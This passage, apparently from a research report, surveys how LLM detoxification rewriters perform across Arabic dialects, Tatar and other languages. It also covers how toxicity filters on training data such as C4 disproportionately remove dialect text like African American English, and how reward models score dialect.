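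The second pass can only help with toxicity that the classifier recognises. If an insult is missing from both the lexicon and the classifier's training data, the software neither marks it nor sends it back for another rewrite. Repeated passes also damaged some rewrites. The model sometimes replaced the message with a generic sentence such as "Please be kind", which passes a toxicity classifier but loses the writer's meaning.

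Focusing on individual words can also leave the abuse intact. In one English message, the sender used a slang term to demand that the recipient describe her breasts. The system replaced the term with "breasts" but kept the demand.

### Rewriting in Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers mostly write standard Arabic in formal settings and often use a regional dialect online. In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 10,500 harmful posts in standard Arabic and in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects, which produced 84,000 rewrites.

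Deleting an insult is often not enough, because the insult may express the writer's point. In one example, the writer replies to an opponent, "No, you are the dog, you pig". The rewrite keeps the accusation that the opponent is the one behaving unacceptably but removes the animal names.

Three native speakers, from Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Egypt, rated all eight rewrites of 300 posts.

| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
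|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 92.9% | 92.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini, three dialects | 91.9–92.4% | 89.4–91.7% | 13.8–17.5% |
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, three dialects | 87.3–87.6% | 91.6–91.8% | 24.2–24.8% |

The remaining 7% to 13% in the first column are not all failures, because raters could also mark a post as having no offence to remove. But El-Haj had already detected and regenerated refusals and rewrites that substantially changed the meaning, so unfiltered output would probably score lower. GPT-5 added content in about a quarter of its dialect rewrites, and a site that publishes one of these under the user's name attributes to them something they never wrote.

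The models removed the offence about as often whichever dialect they wrote in. This doesn't show that they recognise regional insults equally well, because El-Haj did not break the results down by the dialect of the original post. No one rated whether the rewrites sounded like the intended dialect. In a comparison of vocabulary, GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine rewrites were both closest to a collection of Egyptian texts, so a Gulf user might find the Gulf rewrites polite but foreign.

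### Choosing among 180 Tatar rewrites

Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, had little training data for detoxification. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) machine-translated Russian detoxification pairs into Tatar and kept 38,380 of them. They trained three variants of mT0 on these pairs. For each message, Tatoxa generates 60 candidates from each variant and picks the one with the best combination of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

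| Method | Joint score, competition sentences | Joint score, 701 new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa has an advantage over the language models because it selects candidates using the same kinds of toxicity classifier and similarity model that later score them. Suppose each of its 180 candidates has an independent 2% chance of keeping an insult that the classifier misses. There would then be a 97% chance that at least one does, and that candidate would rank well because it stays close to the original. Alimova and colleagues report no human ratings of Tatoxa's output, so the effect on readers is unknown.

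Deletion scored higher than Claude and GPT-5 on the competition sentences because it changed so little. Its similarity score was 0.896, compared with 0.734 for GPT-5. GPT-5's rewrites were less toxic, with a non-toxicity score of 0.900 against 0.777 for deletion, and readers might prefer them in many cases.

Tatar also shows why a rewriter should not assume that substituted letters are a disguise. Alimova and colleagues explain that many people type similar-looking Russian letters because they lack a Tatar keyboard. The team provided two reference rewrites for such messages, one that keeps the Russian letters and one in standard spelling.

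### What lexicon updates and substitution detection would add

Dang and D'Elia recommend that detoxification systems add dynamic lexicon updating and character-substitution detection to deal with masked words, emoji and new slang, but they did not test either. In the sentence about the dog, restoring disguised spellings could identify "mrda", which GemDetox had already removed. A regularly updated lexicon could include "vale pico", which GemDetox missed.

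Neither addition would have prevented the error with "perra". A lexicon that lists the word as an insult could make that error more likely, because GemDetox passes every match to the model. The prompt should therefore include each matched word's harmless uses and tell the model that it may leave the word unchanged.

Normalisation needs more care in a rewriter than in a detector, because people will read the rewriter's output. The software can use a normalised copy of the text to locate the offensive word, then edit only that part of the original. The rest, such as Russian letters in a Tatar message or "ene" in a Chilean one, would stay as the writer typed it.

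For the last step, a site should use a different detector from the one that found the toxic words, preferably one it has tested on local insults. It should also compare the rewrite with the original. If the rewriter returns a flagged message unchanged, as happened with "BC" in the Hinglish sample, either the detector or the rewriter is wrong, and a moderator should review the message.

A site can test a rewriter on the paired messages it uses to test its detector or, for Korean, on KOTOX. Speakers of the language variety can count how many rewrites keep an insult, how many change a harmless word and how many add a claim. The site should report these counts separately, because a rewrite that calls someone's girlfriend worthless should not earn credit for being fluent.

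Protasov and colleagues argue that detoxification tools should suggest rewrites and leave the choice to the user. The dog's owner would notice "girlfriend" and reject it. Someone who intends an insult can also reject the suggestion, so the site still needs to run a toxicity detector on what the user posts.

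## Filtering the training data of language models

Developers of language models run toxicity detectors over millions or billions of web pages before training and remove the pages they flag. The model then learns less about how the people who wrote those pages use language. Forum users can complain when their comments disappear, but nobody tells a web page's author that a filter removed it from a training set.

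Detectors are also used later, to steer a model away from toxic words as it generates text or to score the finished model's output. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see what developers disclose. The developers of T5 and Falcon filtered with word lists, and those of Qwen and OLMo with toxicity classifiers. The developers of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering out harmful text in their reports. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from a few open datasets.

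### Two pages and one word list

The best-documented filter produced C4, a collection of 365 million web pages used to train T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe its main steps:

1. Keep pages that a language identifier considers at least 99% likely to be English.
2. Drop lines that have fewer than three words or lack a final punctuation mark.
3. Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
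4. Drop the whole page if any word on it appears in a list of "bad" words, originally written for search suggestions.

On one invented page, a man writing in African American English thanks the friends who helped him move house and calls one of them by a reclaimed slur. On another, someone abuses a neighbour at length and tells her to "f\*ck off". Language identifiers are more likely to reject the first page, but if both pages pass the first three steps, the fourth step drops the entire first page because the slur is on the filter's list. The list does not include "f\*ck", so the second page goes into the training data.

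A toxicity classifier could make the same two mistakes. If it rated the friendly page as more toxic than the abusive one, no threshold would remove the abusive page and keep the friendly one.

The word list used to filter C4, a dataset of web text, removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. Nobody labelled the pages for toxicity, so these figures don't show how many were removed wrongly. But in a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics. The researchers recommend against using word lists to filter web data.

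*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports disguised words in pages that C4's filter kept. One page contained "fuk", and another contained a swear word with its first four letters replaced by asterisks. Native speakers of African American English judged both texts inappropriate for a language model to produce. These examples show that disguised words can survive the filter, but not how often.

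A filter that drops a page for one listed word is more likely to remove long pages. If a writer uses a listed word once in every 10,000 words on average, the filter will drop about 5% of their 500-word pages and 39% of their 5,000-word pages.

### How much dialect is left

Deas and colleagues estimated the share of African American English in 12 training collections. The share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, not counting FineWeb-Edu, a deliberately narrow collection of educational text that they used as a baseline.

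| Collection | Documents in African American English |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The counts behind the two C4 rows imply that the word list removed 37% of the pages in the dialect, close to the earlier estimate of 42%. But even without the list, the dialect's share would have been only 0.11%, so most of the shortage must come from the choice of sources or from other filters.

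The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 pages that software had classified as African American English. Even among pages classified with at least 90% confidence, the readers found features of the dialect on only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The readers thought 51% of the pages in the filtered C4 that had such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

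Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower average scores to the dialect pages than to those in mainstream English. This may not show bias against the dialect, because the researchers chose the dialect pages with the same software. If many of them were also lists of search terms, a quality filter should have scored them lower.

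Quality filters, which often select text that resembles Wikipedia or other trusted sources, deserve at least as much scrutiny as toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on web text that named people. C4's word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin, and Perspective API removed about 0.1%. Two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tested whether the scores Dolma's filters gave to slang terms were related to how well a model trained on Dolma predicted those terms. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, but its performance was not significantly related to toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but replacing just the toxicity filter might not recover the missing slang.

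A more recent design removes a fixed share of the data. *Apertus* (2025) trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages to filter the data of a multilingual model, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This prevents one language from losing a far larger share of its documents than another, but it doesn't protect dialects within a language in the same way. The filter also removes 5% regardless of how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least four out of five removed documents would be harmless.

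### Detoxified models in 2021

Two studies from 2021 measured how detoxification affected models' handling of dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2. One trained the model further on harmless comments. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. A third, GeDi, combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxicity. The last produced ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four depended on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels.

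The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(i) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

The researchers used harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so topic could not explain the result. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap also widened as the researchers strengthened the other methods.

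Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models produced less toxic text but were worse at staying on topic when the prompt was in African American English. When workers judged which continuation stayed on topic better, they chose GeDi's only half as often for these prompts as for white-aligned ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to labels that led the methods to treat the dialect itself as toxic. They had used Perspective to select harmless tweets, so the test probably left out harmless dialect tweets that Perspective misjudged.

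To test training-data filtering, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model separately on C4 and on three versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. The table gives the share of harmless prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

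| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1 reduced toxic output considerably and hardly affected predictions of the least toxic text. The strictest threshold discarded 78% of the documents, and the model trained on the rest predicted text overall about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

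Filtering raised the loss on tweets in African American English more than on white-aligned tweets. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets, so a filter based on it would tend to remove more of the dialect. But Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on C4 with the same number of documents removed at random, and shrinking a collection by 78% could raise the loss on a rare dialect more than on a common one even if the filter were unbiased.

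### When the filter also grades the model

Even for the most strictly filtered model, Perspective labeled at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of African American English prompts, compared with 14% of white-aligned prompts. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found no such gap. Their average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

The ratings also show that once detoxification had removed most of the real toxicity, the detector's mistakes accounted for many of the remaining high scores. After Welbl and colleagues applied strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. One that scored 0.90 described a beer with fennel pollen. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share mentioning the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% for the most strictly filtered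 one.

Researchers used Perspective to label or filter training data and then to judge the resulting models, a practice that Hartmann and colleagues call circular in their review of 241 Perspective papers. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which supplied the prompts for Welbl's test, also measured toxicity with Perspective. If the detector mistakes harmless dialect for abuse, the filter removes the dialect, and a model that avoids the dialect then gets a better score.

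Both the filter and the final test can also miss disguised abuse. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 toxic documents, 200 of them disguised, and a detector catches 90% of the plain ones and 30% of the disguised ones.

| | Plain | Disguised | Detector's recall on this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 78% |
| After filtering | 80 | 140 | 52% |

Filtering removes 78% of the toxic documents, but disguised documents make up nearly two thirds of the toxic ones that remain. If the model's toxic output has the same mix, a detector with the same weaknesses as the filter will miss almost half of it.

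Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a detector must be independent of the models it evaluates. They base their account of circularity on published papers and did not measure its extent. Using a different detector may not be enough to remove the circularity. Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's output with a BERT classifier instead of Perspective, but they trained it on Jigsaw's comments, so it could share some of Perspective's errors.

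### The case for filtering

Human raters in Welbl's study confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. The average toxicity rating of the model's continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned ones. A developer who stopped filtering in order to protect dialect speakers could therefore expose them to more toxic text from the model.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the control that the 2021 experiment lacked, removing an equal number of harmless sentences. The researchers trained small models on a collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced social bias in the model and slightly harmed its performance. Removing harmless sentences instead harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly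 improved performance but barely reduced bias, so rewriting is not an obvious replacement for removal. The experiment did not test larger models or dialect.

But removing all toxic text also has a drawback. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on some toxic text were better at recognising toxicity. They produced more toxic text at first, but later training reduced it more easily. Too much toxic data could weaken this advantage. Developers can also label toxic documents instead of deleting them. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Llama 3's developers detected toxic content without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

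### Dialect in later training and current models

After the first round of training, many developers use a reward model to train the language model to give answers people prefer. The reward model scores possible answers, and the language model learns to produce ones with high scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer giving the PIN, but it scored the answer giving the PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

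All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The translation rules may have produced awkward sentences that deserved lower scores, so the evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower is weak.

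When the prompt was in the translated dialect, every reward model preferred a reply in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The preference is harder to defend when a model is continuing or editing someone's own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six downloadable models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets. All six preferred standard continuations even when the text began in African American English. Part of this preference could arise because Gemini wrote the standard versions, and machine-written text may be easier for another model to predict. The study didn't trace the preference to training-data filters.

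### Checks that would reveal the harm

A developer can check a filter before spending money on a large training run:

1. Run matched dialect and standard texts through every filter, including those for language and quality. Report the share each filter removes, and do the same for plain and disguised abuse.
2. Ask speakers of the dialect to label random samples of both the removed and the kept documents.
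3. Train one small model on the filtered data and another after removing the same amount of text at random. Compare their loss on the matched dialect texts.
4. Have people grade the finished model's output, or use a detector trained on different labels.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran a check similar to the second one, but for mentions of gender and origin instead of dialect. Two students read 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this percentage may not hold for everything such filters remove. The researchers also found 2,948 sentences that passed all four filters but were classified by a newer detector as toxic or demeaning to a group. The students often disagreed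 with the newer detectors too, so some of these sentences were probably harmless.

Perspective scored only 0.6% of C4's documents above 0.5, so the sample of kept documents has to be large. A developer can find disguised abuse faster by running normalisation software over a larger sample of kept documents and reading those where it restores a swear word. This will not find code words, so labellers should still read some kept documents chosen at random.
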